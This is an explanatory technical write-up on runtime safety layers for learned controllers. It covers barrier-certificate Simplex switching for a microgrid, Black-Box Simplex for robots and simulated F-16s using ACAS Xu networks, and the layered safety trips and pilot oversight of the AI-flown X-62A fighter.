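In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network's command would raise the voltage by 0.3 percentage points per period. An expansion with n = 1 gives ĥ = 9 − x² − 0.6x, and the error bound λ is 0.3² = 0.09. At a deviation of 2.5 points, ĥ − λ is 2.75 − 1.5 − 0.09 = 1.16, so the command may pass. One period later the deviation is 2.8 points and ĥ − λ is 1.16 − 1.68 − 0.09 = −0.61, so the backup takes over. The network's command would have taken the voltage to 3.1 points above the target. If the operating range were 5 points either side of the target, its upper limit would move in to 4.7, so the second half of the rule would not affect this example.

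Damare and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the plant safe if it starts in a recoverable state, but their proof has a small gap. They treat ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the period, although the formula bounds h only at the end. The check would therefore miss a voltage that crossed its limit and came back within one period. This is unlikely in the 3.2 milliseconds used here, and checking the lowest value of the expansion over the whole period would rule it out.

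The calculation of λ is another weak point. The team used a general optimisation routine in MATLAB. Such a routine can settle on a local maximum and miss a higher one, which would make the error bound too small.

### Three periods before the limit

The team tested the design on RTDS, a simulator that runs detailed power network models in real time, not on a physical microgrid. They used three set-ups: solar panels connected to the main grid, solar panels and the diesel generator without the grid, and solar panels and the diesel generator with a discharging battery.

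To test whether the rule intervenes too early, they replaced the network with a dummy controller that steadily pushed the voltage up. Over 100 runs with the solar panels connected to the grid, the backup took over on average after 127.4 control periods, at 492.1 volts, which is 2.3 volts below the limit. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 periods. The margin of about three periods, or 9 milliseconds, is small, and some of it may be necessary because the backup needs time to reverse a rising voltage. But the test covers only one kind of fault, and a faster or more erratic one might produce a different margin.

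The paper gives no running time for the check. It argues that evaluating a polynomial takes much less computation than finding reachable states. This is plausible, since the time-limited reachability method from the pendulum case would take at least ten of the microgrid's control periods. The switching logic ran inside the real-time simulator, so it evidently kept up with the 3.2-millisecond steps there. The worst-case execution time on an inverter's own processor would still need measurement or analysis.

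The neural network ran on a computer outside the campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, mostly because of the connection, so every command arrived one period late. The rule tests each command against the current state, not the state the network used to compute it. A late command therefore still has to pass the check, though it may control the voltage less well.

To test manipulated inputs, the team used an algorithm that follows the network's gradients to find small input changes that produce a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states for each set-up, the search found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. In all 19, the network alone drove the voltage past the limit, but the switching logic kept the voltage safe. These failures are so rare that the 100 ordinary runs had almost no chance of revealing them, which is a good argument for having the lower layer. The guarantee assumes that the switching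 logic reads the true state. If an attacker falsified those measurements too, the switching logic would predict from the wrong starting point.

### Returning control to the network

After an intervention, the switching logic returns control to the network when

h(x) ≥ mη|ḣ(x)|

where ḣ is the rate at which h is changing and m is a whole number that the designer chooses. At its present rate, h would then need at least m periods to reach zero. The state must also be far enough inside the operating range that no command could take it out within m periods. With m = 2, the backup kept control for an average of 7 or 8 periods, depending on the set-up, and with m = 4 for 16 to 19, which is at most about 61 milliseconds.

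Damare and colleagues describe this return rule as a heuristic that cannot affect safety. As printed, however, the decision logic tests the network's command only if the network is already in control, so the first command after a return skips the ĥ − λ test. The margin in the return rule makes harm unlikely, and applying the test to that first command too would close the gap. The group's earlier design, in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020), is stricter because it requires the switching condition to be false whenever the return condition is true.

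### Retraining after an intervention

In early Simplex systems, an advanced controller that had failed stayed off until someone re-enabled it, and nothing corrected the fault. The Neural Simplex Architecture adds a module that retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, but they do not reach the plant. The module simulates each command for a single step, scores the result, penalises any command that would have triggered a switch to the backup, and updates the network.

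The penalty was essential. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train networks to balance a simulated inverted pendulum. In one, the backup's command replaced every unrecoverable command, and the training algorithm learned only from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm received the network's unrecoverable command together with a large penalty. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on replacements issued at least one unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. The result was the same for two training algorithms. A safety layer that corrects a network's commands during training without penalizing them can leave the network dependent on the layer.

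They also retrained a network that drives a simulated rover through 12 fixed obstacles, with a backup that brakes and then picks a new direction. The recoverable region follows the stopping-distance rule of the car example, with a small safety distance added. The backup intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. The team compared the old and new networks on the same 1,000 starts, without a backup. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on situations that the rover meets. The number of runs that timed out first rose from 35 to 50, after 50,000 updates, and then fell to 22.

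A third case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove an excessive dose, so the backup can only turn the pump off. The original network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and after only 61 updates it did so in none. The team had deliberately undertrained the original network, so the improvement looks larger than it would in practice.

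For the microgrid, Damare and colleagues tried a form of retraining that needs no simulation because it learns from the backup's commands and the plant's measured response. The training data still include the network's rejected commands with their penalties, which may explain why this retraining did not fail as the pendulum training on replacements had. The results were similar to those of retraining with simulation. With m = 3 or 4, the retrained networks no longer failed from any of the states that the attack had found. With m = 2, some failures remained because the backup was in control for less time, which meant less retraining. The team retested only the states used for retraining and did not report a new search, so the networks may still fail from other states.

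On a laptop, retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the return condition became true, so the new network could not take over immediately. Such a delay does not affect safety, because the backup remains in control. Retraining also requires no new proof, because the certificate depends only on the plant and the backup.

### When the plant model is wrong

The proof uses the plant model throughout, to show that the backup keeps h positive, to calculate ĥ, and to find λ and the shrunken operating range. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the model predicts that the voltage will rise by 0.3 percentage points per period, but it actually rises by 0.6. At a deviation of 2.5 points, the predicted deviation is 2.8, so the check lets the command pass, but the actual deviation reaches 3.1 before the next check. An error in the model of the backup is worse, because the backup may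 then fail to bring the voltage back even if it takes over on time.

Damare and colleagues derived their certificates from a simplified MATLAB model that leaves out the dynamics of the transmission lines, and compared the model with the more detailed simulator. Over 100 runs for each set-up, the average difference in voltage was 0.2 volts with the solar panels alone and 1.0 volt with all three sources, with a maximum of 1.4 volts. This is close agreement, but all these runs used the backup controller, so they do not show how well the model predicts the effect of an unusual command from the neural network.

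The microgrid can also change while it runs. In separate tests, the team disconnected the diesel generator, or both the generator and the battery, after the voltage had settled. The neural network kept the voltage close to its target, with a drop of little more than 0.1 per cent. But a certificate derived for three sources does not apply to a microgrid that has lost one. A battery causes a similar problem because it follows different equations when charging and discharging. The 2022 experiments avoided this by keeping the battery either charging or discharging throughout each run.

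The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), addresses both problems. It covers hybrid systems, which have several modes with different equations, and plants for which engineers have only an approximate model with a known limit on its error. In the preprint, Damare and colleagues list a correctness proof for the hybrid case and new experiments on a complex model of a real microgrid. On average, the backup still took over only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The voltage stayed safe under attacks on the network, even with an approximate model.

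According to Stony Brook University's *Ph.D. Proposal Defense*, the notice for Damare's doctoral proposal, a limit on the model's error has to enter the definition of the certificate, the switching condition and the method for deriving the certificate. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the true rate of change can differ from the model by up to e points per period. At the edge, where x = 3, the backup pulls the voltage inwards at 0.3 points per period, but the error may push it outwards at e. The certificate therefore holds only if e is at most 0.3. With a larger error, the designer needs a stronger backup, a better model or a different certificate.

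The guarantee also depends on the error limit being correct. The 1.4-volt difference in the 2022 comparison is the largest the team observed between two simulations, so it isn't a proven limit for a real microgrid.

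## Aircraft collision avoidance with an unverified backup controller

Engineers could analyse the backup controllers for the pendulum and the microgrid in advance, but for many plants nobody knows how to do this. If the plant and its limits are linear, standard methods can derive a backup and a switching rule together. No such direct method exists for a nonlinear plant, such as a group of fast aircraft that must keep apart. The controllers that work well on nonlinear plants, including neural networks and programs that solve an optimisation problem in every control period, are about as hard to verify as the learned controller they would back up.

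*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021), from Stony Brook University, describes a way to use unverified backup controllers in cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which software controls something physical. The design is called the Black-Box Simplex Architecture because it requires no knowledge of the inside of either controller. In every period, the system checks that one particular plan works from the present state, and it keeps the last plan that passed. This check replaces a proof that the backup works from every state.

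### One cycle of Black-Box Simplex

The plan is a list of commands, one for each control period. It begins with the command that the learned controller has just proposed, and the backup fills in the rest to bring the plant somewhere safe. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, define one cycle in five steps:

1. The learned controller reads the state and proposes a command.
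2. The backup builds a plan that starts with this command.
3. The switching logic checks the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If not, the stored plan stays.
4. The switching logic sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, it stays on the list and the plant repeats it.
5. The plant moves to its next state.

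A plan is permanently safe if the plant stays within its limits while it follows the plan's list of commands and while it repeats the last command forever afterward. A computer can simulate the list but not the endless repetition, so every application needs an argument that the plant will stay safe after the list ends. For example, a parked car with its brakes on will stay parked, and two aircraft that are flying straight and moving apart will keep moving apart.

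For example, suppose the car from the first section is 29.5 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and the switching logic accepts the plan "hold this speed for a tenth of a second, then brake fully". One period later the car is 27.5 metres from the wall and the learned controller proposes to accelerate. The switching logic rejects the plan "accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake fully" because the car would hit the wall. It follows the rest of the stored plan instead, braking fully and stopping the car 2.5 metres from the wall. The learned controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes, without the separate return condition used for the microgrid.

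The switching logic never generates commands itself. If the backup controller crashes or the check runs out of time, the aircraft continues with the stored plan.

### What the two theorems assume

Sheikhi and colleagues prove that if the first stored plan is permanently safe and the check accepts only permanently safe plans, the plant stays within its limits at every step, whatever the two controllers output.

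The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start by assumption. Suppose it is permanently safe from the current state. Step 3 either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. Step 4 then sends the first command of a permanently safe plan, so the next state is within the limits and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at every step.

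A safe first plan is much easier to supply than a verified backup, because the plan has to work from only one state. Robots that start at rest can stay at rest, and aircraft with enough space between them can fly in circles. The check is harder to get right, and like the microgrid's, it needs an accurate model of the plant. "Permanently safe" means safe for every disturbance the model allows. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that traditional proofs about a backup also need an accurate model, but a traditional proof uses the model once, while this design must run it in every control period.

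The safety theorem also holds for a useless check that rejects everything, in which case the aircraft would circle for ever. A further theorem, on transparency, gives conditions under which the learned controller's commands always reach the plant:

- every command it proposes leads to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists
- the backup always finds a permanently safe plan beginning with that command if there is one
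- the check accepts every permanently safe plan and no others

The proof follows the cycle. A safe plan exists, the backup finds one, the check accepts it, and step 4 sends that plan's first command, which is the learned controller's command. With disturbances, the proof also requires a single plan that is safe under all of them, because a fixed list of commands cannot adjust to the gust that occurs.

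Real backups and checks will not fully meet these conditions. An optimiser can miss a solution, and a check can run out of time. Such failures reduce performance rather than safety, but the theorem does not quantify the loss. The team's experiments with robots show that it can be almost total.

### Robots that cross a circle

The robots are simulated points on a plane. They start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the point opposite, so they all head for the centre at once. They receive new accelerations every 0.3 seconds. Two robots count as colliding if they come closer than 1.7 units.

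Both controllers in this study use model predictive control, and neither is a neural network. Each repeatedly chooses the next ten accelerations to minimise a cost that rises as robots get closer together. The main controller's cost also rises with the distance to the targets, and the backup's cost also rises if robots are not moving out of the circle. The optimiser is not guaranteed to find a safe answer, and the team made unsafe versions by cutting its search short.

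In a run with seven robots, the backup controller failed at the eleventh step and proposed paths that crossed. The switching logic rejected that plan and used the stored one. The team kept the stored plan in control from then on, and it brought all seven robots out safely. In a harder run with 12 robots, the switching logic rejected ten plans. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

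The check in this study can miss collisions between robots on parallel paths. It requires the robots to stay 1.7 units apart throughout the plan, then tests whether any of the straight lines along which they would coast afterwards cross. If none do, the paper concludes that the robots can never collide. However, a fast robot could overtake a slow one on a parallel line half a unit away, which is close enough to count as a collision. This is unlikely here because the backup sends the robots outwards in different directions, but the safety theorem requires a correct check, and the published one is not quite correct. Computing each pair's closest approach would fix this.

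The successful run with 12 robots was also atypical. In repeated runs with 12, an average of only 8 per cent of robots reached their targets, and the spread of the results suggests that in each run either all arrived or none did. With 13 or more, none arrived. When two robots were about to collide, the switching logic switched every robot to the stored plan, which drove them all outwards. Control then returned to the main controller, the robots converged again, and the cycle repeated.

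Sheikhi and colleagues reduced this problem with command blending. When the check rejects a plan, the switching logic gives one of the robots in conflict its stored commands, leaves the others with their new ones, and checks the mixture. If the mixture fails, the logic moves another robot to its stored commands and checks again, repeating this until a mixture passes. After one round per robot, the mixture is the complete stored plan, which is already known to be safe. Every mixture has to pass the same check, so the safety theorem still applies. The success rate rose to 99 per cent with 12 robots and 94 per cent with 13, and fell to 59 per cent with 16. The extra rounds take computing time, but the switching logic can stop at any point and use the stored plan.

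### Checking sets of states with zonotopes

A simulation follows one path from one starting state, but real sensors only show that the state lies within some range, and disturbances widen that range over time. The check must therefore calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at each step, and confirm that the whole set is safe.

Sheikhi and colleagues represent these sets as zonotopes. To draw one, start with a point and smear it along a line segment, which gives a line. Smearing the line along another segment gives a parallelogram, and a third segment gives a hexagon. In symbols, a zonotope with centre c and segments g₁ to gₙ is the set of all points

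c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ, with each α between −1 and 1

Linear motion is easy to apply to this shape. If the plant's next state is a matrix times its present state, the computer gets the exact next set by multiplying the centre and each segment by that matrix. To include a new disturbance, it adds more segments to the list.

For seven robots, the state has 28 numbers: a position and a velocity in two directions for each robot. The team first assumed errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's measured position and velocity. The zonotope needed 112 segments, and calculating its bounds at every step of the plan took about 1.5 milliseconds. The team then included a disturbance of up to 0.02 in every number at every step. This added 28 segments per step, for a total of 364 after 12 steps, and the calculation took about 2 milliseconds. Both times are less than 1 per cent of the 300-millisecond control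 period, but the team measured them on a laptop and did not establish a worst-case execution time.

The sets grow because the plan is a fixed list of commands that does not correct errors. A velocity error of 0.1 shifts a robot by 0.36 units over 12 steps, on top of the initial position error of 0.1. Two robots with such errors in opposite directions could be 0.92 units closer than planned, more than half the required 1.7. The check therefore rejects some plans that would have been safe. A backup that accounted for the uncertainty might produce plans that keep the robots farther apart, but the team's controllers did not account for it.

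### The ACAS Xu neural networks

The backup in the aircraft study is a set of neural networks from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control. TCAS, the current system on airliners, uses hand-written rules. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead write a probabilistic model of how encounters develop, and a computer uses it to work out the best advice for each situation in advance.

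*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form. A version of the horizontal table with about 1/180 as many entries still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to approximate the table. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used. That network takes the distance between the aircraft, their angles and their speeds, and selects one of five outputs: a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to either side, a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side, or "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on how the aircraft flies.

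These networks became a standard test for verification tools. The 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues still includes them, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds each. But the checks concern individual outputs, for example that the network commands a turn if another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. They do not show that a series of outputs keeps two aircraft apart.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for near collisions that could occur when an aircraft follows the networks' advice. They started from states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, the standard limit for a near collision, and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the networks' advice would lead to the later ones. They rounded the states to a grid to make the search finite, then replayed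 each dangerous path on the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, the search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear.

Random testing would probably have missed most of these cases. In encounters where the aircraft were also approaching each other in altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 near collisions. Bak and Tran proved that the networks are safe with rounded inputs if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they found another near collision just below that range.

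Christensen and colleagues describe a different layer for such networks, called a safety net. Engineers compare the network with the table at every entry and store the entries that the network gets wrong. In flight, the computer checks this short list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. Using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, the researchers found networks that were right for at least 97 per cent of entries. For the horizontal version, the network and list together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The check requires only a lookup, but it guarantees agreement with the table only at the table's own entries, and nobody has formally proved that the table's advice is safe. Black-Box Simplex checks where the aircraft would go instead of using the table.

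### From three aircraft to fifteen

The Stony Brook team simulated F-16 fighters, each with 16 state variables. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle 70,000 or 90,000 feet across and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second (about 246 metres per second). The main controller is an ordinary autopilot that steers each aircraft to a point on the far side, so the backup is the only learned part of the system.

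The networks were at a disadvantage here. Their designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, but the team ran a copy on each aircraft against every other aircraft and used the turn advice for the closest conflict. The networks also assume that an aircraft begins to turn immediately, whereas an F-16 has to roll first.

To build a plan, the backup applies the autopilot's command in simulation, and then the networks steer the simulated aircraft until they are safely apart. The plan passes the check if no aircraft stalls or exceeds the model's other limits, every pair keeps the required separation, and at the end every aircraft is nearly level and the distance between each pair has been growing for several seconds. The last condition is sound for aircraft that then fly straight, because once the distance between two aircraft in steady straight flight starts to grow, it keeps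 growing. In the first stored plan, every aircraft flies in clockwise circles.

The team compared these flights with flights in which the networks overrode the autopilot directly, without a check. The required separation was 1,500 feet:

| Aircraft | Closest approach without the check (feet) | Closest approach with the check (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 277 | above 1,500 |
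| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

Four aircraft flew safely with or without the check, but the networks alone forced wide detours. With the check, the aircraft stayed much closer to their intended straight lines. For seven aircraft, the team also changed the required separation to 1,000 and 500 feet, and the aircraft passed closer together each time. This required changing one number in the check, whereas the original system would have needed a new table and retrained networks. With seven and fifteen aircraft, the flights settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

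With fifteen aircraft, the margin is only half a foot, which an aircraft flying at 807 feet per second covers in 0.6 milliseconds. The main reserve is the 1,000 feet between the required separation and the near-collision limit. It has to cover every difference between the model and the actual aircraft, because the check used plain simulation without sensor errors or wind. An aircraft that followed a stored plan for half a minute with a heading error of one degree would end up about 420 feet to the side. If two aircraft each drifted that far towards each other, they would use up most of the reserve. Zonotopes work well for the robots' linear motion, but the fifteen F-16s have 240 variables and nonlinear equations, and Sheikhi and colleagues doubt that existing reachability tools could handle them.

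The design also relies on every aircraft cooperating. The switching logic stores a joint plan for the whole group and requires every member's state. Katz and colleagues point out that an intruder may have no collision avoidance system, and an outside aircraft that joins the circle would not follow the plan.

### Seven seconds of look-ahead

The switching logic must simulate each plan within the two seconds before the next decision. On the team's laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, each second of flight takes 15/55 = 0.27 seconds to simulate, so it can simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds available.

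The manoeuvre takes much longer than the check can simulate in the time available. If all fifteen aircraft turn right at 3 degrees per second, the strongest advice the networks give, they stay evenly spaced on a circle that at first keeps shrinking. At 807 feet per second, their turn has a radius of about 15,400 feet, so a circle that starts 90,000 feet across stops shrinking once each aircraft has turned through about 71 degrees, which takes 24 seconds. The aircraft also need time to roll into the turn, and the check requires several seconds of growing distances at the end, so an initial plan must cover roughly 30 seconds. This is consistent with Katz and colleagues' statement that collision avoidance systems are most active in the last minute before an impact. Simulating 30 seconds for fifteen aircraft would take about 8 seconds, four times the time available. A real-time system with this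 limit would reject such plans and leave the aircraft flying in their initial circles. The published flights avoided this problem because simulated aircraft can wait for the check to finish.

Parallel computing could make the simulation fast enough. The simulated aircraft influence each other only through the networks' advice, so each can run on its own processor core, and the cores need to exchange positions only when the advice is updated. Fifteen cores could simulate up to 110 seconds of flight in two seconds, not counting the time to run the networks and exchange data. The backup needs one simulation to build its plan, and the switching logic needs a separate one to check the plan because the backup is unverified. If both simulations run on the same cores within the two seconds, each can cover up to 55 seconds of flight, which is still enough.

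The aircraft also keep moving while the check runs, each flying about 1,600 feet in two seconds. The five-step cycle treats computation as instantaneous, but a real system would have to predict where the aircraft will be when the check finishes and plan from there.

Spare computing power can also make the check less intrusive. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. The first, like Black-Box Simplex, tests a plan that runs the main controller for one period and then switches to the backup. The second, gatekeeper, also tests plans that switch later, which helps if the backup would fail now but succeed after the main controller has made some progress. In a simulated corridor with a fast-moving obstacle, the one-period check left the main controller in charge for 55 per cent of the time, and the robot never reached its goal. Gatekeeper left the main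 controller in charge for 87.5 per cent of the time, and the robot reached its goal.

Testing the candidate plans one after another took 10.86 milliseconds on average, and testing them in parallel took 1.30 milliseconds, about the same as the one-period check. Parallel testing helped less in a motorway test, where it reduced the time from 3.63 to 2.97 milliseconds. Gatekeeper tests the longest plan first, and in the motorway test that plan probably passed, which left little to run in parallel.

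## The AI-flown X-62A fighter and its nested safety layers

The F-16s in the Stony Brook collision study were simulated, but learned controllers have flown a real one since December 2022. The aircraft is the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. It first flew in 1992, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* says only one was built. It was originally designed to imitate other aircraft. A computer changes how it responds to the controls so that students can feel how a different design would fly. A 2022 upgrade added enough computing power to run neural networks. The Air Force calls these learned controllers agents.

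The published safety case for the X-62A relies mainly on long flight experience with its lower layers and on a human pilot who can take over, whereas the pendulum and microgrid designs relied on a calculated region of safe states.

### From simulated opponents to live targets

Agents from two programmes made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. One programme's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The other programme was Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its agents practised dogfighting, or close-range combat, against simulated aircraft flown by other AI agents.

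In September 2023, ACE agents began dogfighting against human pilots in ordinary F-16s. The flights started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. DARPA has not said who won, because the results are classified.

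The test pilots on board never had to disengage an agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 test flights are a small sample. Even if no pilot had intervened in any of them, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so they did not all test the same system. Kohler does not report how often the automatic protections intervened.

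In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had flown the X-62A in a missile-evasion exercise. The Aviationist reports more than 100 test points (individual planned trials) and says engineers updated the agent within hours. The students who ran the trials also assessed new monitoring algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. The article gives no results for these algorithms.

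In April 2026, an agent flying the X-62A used data from the jet's infrared pod to track a T-38 training jet and steer into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Agents had previously worked from simulated target data, so the live sensor introduced a new source of error. If the pod gave the wrong position for the target, the agent could fly smoothly to the wrong place, and a limit on speed or acceleration would not detect the mistake.

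In July 2026, DARPA (2026) reported that an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, under a programme called VENOM.

### Five layers between the agent and the ground

The agent's own limits are the top layer of protection. ACE agents learned to dogfight over billions of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live flights. The flights led to another limit, because pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. *Autonomy for the World*, a page from Shield AI, one of the contractors, reports that engineers then added a training restriction that ties closing speed to the distance from the opponent.

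A limit learned in training makes dangerous commands rarer but cannot block one. A fixed rule in the agent's code can block a command, but it runs inside the software that the other layers check. Both kinds of limit depend on the agent's inputs. If the limits fail, a lower layer has to keep the aircraft safe.

A safety filter can sit directly below the agent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes an on-paper design for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The filter receives the positions of both aircraft and the network's pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands, then looks for the command closest to the network's that avoids a collision and stays inside the permitted airspace. If it cannot find one,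 it sends an error signal and control passes to the pilot.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a filter around a neural controller in simulation, using a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. The Air Force's account of the dogfights mentions no filter. The April 2026 tests included "enhanced safety rules" that keep an agent within limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which doesn't explain how the rules work. Another filter, Guardrails, has flown on the X-62A with a human pilot at the controls.

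The next layer down is the aircraft's system of safety trips, which monitors more than 200 limits. Hobbs and colleagues list typical variables for such a system, including the following:

- the position of the control surfaces and how fast they are moving
- the angle at which the wing meets the air, and any sideways slip
- airspeed, roll angle and roll rate
- the load on the airframe, in multiples of the force of gravity (g)

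When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The takeover is latched, meaning that the controller does not regain control when the aircraft is back within its limits. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because the situation seems to keep getting worse at first, then slowly improves. If a trip fails to act, the pilot can disengage the controller by hand.

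The safety pilot has the broadest view of any layer. Besides reading the instruments, the pilot can see the other aircraft, the weather and unexpected traffic through the canopy. In Have Leash, the pilot also watches for dangers that the automatic layers do not check, such as the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine. The filter keeps a safe distance from the lead but does not model the wash, so it could avoid a collision by steering into air that makes the wingman lose control. Hobbs and colleagues leave this risk to the pilot's judgement.

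The pilot can also fail. The agent may stay within every limit and still maneuver hard enough to impair the pilot, or the pilot may be distracted or lose sight of the other aircraft. The safety trips only partly compensate for this because they hand control back to the same pilot, so the trips and the pilot are not fully independent layers. A second crew member helps if that person can also fly the aircraft.

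The F-16's own flight controls are the bottom layer. The basic F-16 is slightly unstable by design, so its flight computer constantly measures the aircraft's motion and adjusts the control surfaces, even in level flight. After a trip, the X-62A stops imitating another aircraft or following an agent's commands and responds to the pilot like an ordinary F-16. If these controls fail, no other control layer can take over, and the crew can only eject.

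### Why the test envelope is smaller

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, loads and attitudes in which it can fly safely. The trips confine experiments to a smaller envelope inside it, which gives the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft after a trip. The margin between the two envelopes serves the same purpose as the margin between the trigger threshold and the predefined bounds in ASTM F3269.

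A made-up example shows how quickly an aircraft can cross that gap. Suppose the airframe tolerates 9 g, the trip acts at 7.5 g, and the agent is increasing the load by 6 g per second. The aircraft would reach its structural limit a quarter of a second after the trip point, and detection, switching and the first correction must all happen in that time. With the trip at 8.7 g, only a twentieth of a second would remain. This is consistent with Gray's description of trips, since an aircraft keeps moving towards a limit when the controller changes.

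Any filter must also work inside the smaller envelope, or its corrections will set off the trips. The agent therefore has the least room. Engineers can also use the trip limits in training, by ending a simulated flight whenever the agent crosses one. The drawback of the smaller envelope is that test flights reveal little about how the agent would behave at the true edge of the aircraft's performance. Every trip also ends the trial. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that abrupt trips are too restrictive for machines that need to operate close to their limits.

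### Old safety trips, new agents

Engineers proved the trip system in the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade left it unchanged. Its limits depend on what the aircraft can withstand, so they apply to any experimental controller, including a new neural network. As with the microgrid's certificate, engineers can therefore change the network without repeating the work on the trip system.

The trip design makes flight testing much faster. During the December 2022 flights, engineers swapped one programme's agents for the other's in minutes. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the design "key to accelerating autonomy test", because a team can fly an agent, update it from the results and fly it again within hours. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives 14 hours as the shortest time for some updates.

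Gray says that every test with an agent so far has counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The argument is strong for dangers that the trips measure, such as overstressing the wings, because it does not matter which controller causes the excessive load. It is weaker for collisions, because an agent can fly into another aircraft without exceeding any limit on its own speed, load or attitude. The old trips are no evidence that a new agent will keep its distance, so the dogfights also needed the gradual build-up and the pilots' supervision.

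### Finding unsafe interactions before the flight

Every layer can work as its designers intended while the combination is still dangerous. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases, ideally before anyone builds the system. Traditional hazard analysis starts from parts that break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can also result from a sound command at the wrong moment. Hobbs and colleagues applied it to Have Leash in four steps:

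1. List the losses that nobody would accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. They had five losses, from a death to a failed test, and six hazards, including loss of control and loss of safe separation.
2. Draw every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it sends and the information it receives. The diagram has 17 types of signal inside the wingman aircraft alone.
3. For each signal, ask whether it could lead to a hazard if it were missing, sent in the wrong situation, too early or late, or continued for too long or too short a time.
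4. Work out how each unsafe case could arise, and write a requirement to prevent it.

One unsafe case is a late correction from the filter. The filter solves an optimisation problem in every control period, and a difficult problem may take longer than the period allows. The correction then arrives after the aircraft has moved closer to the lead or to the edge of its airspace. The filter must therefore finish within part of the control period and share a clock with the switch that receives its commands. This is the worst-case execution time problem again, but the analysis gives no figure for it.

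The filter can also conflict with the safety trips. Suppose the wingman is closing too fast and the filter commands a hard turn away. If the turn exceeds a trip limit, the trips disconnect both the network and the filter, and the pilot has to take over in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre, even though both layers worked as designed. The filter must therefore avoid collisions using only manoeuvres that the trips allow. Gentler turns take longer, so the filter would have to start them earlier and would intervene more often. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how large the margin between the two layers should be.

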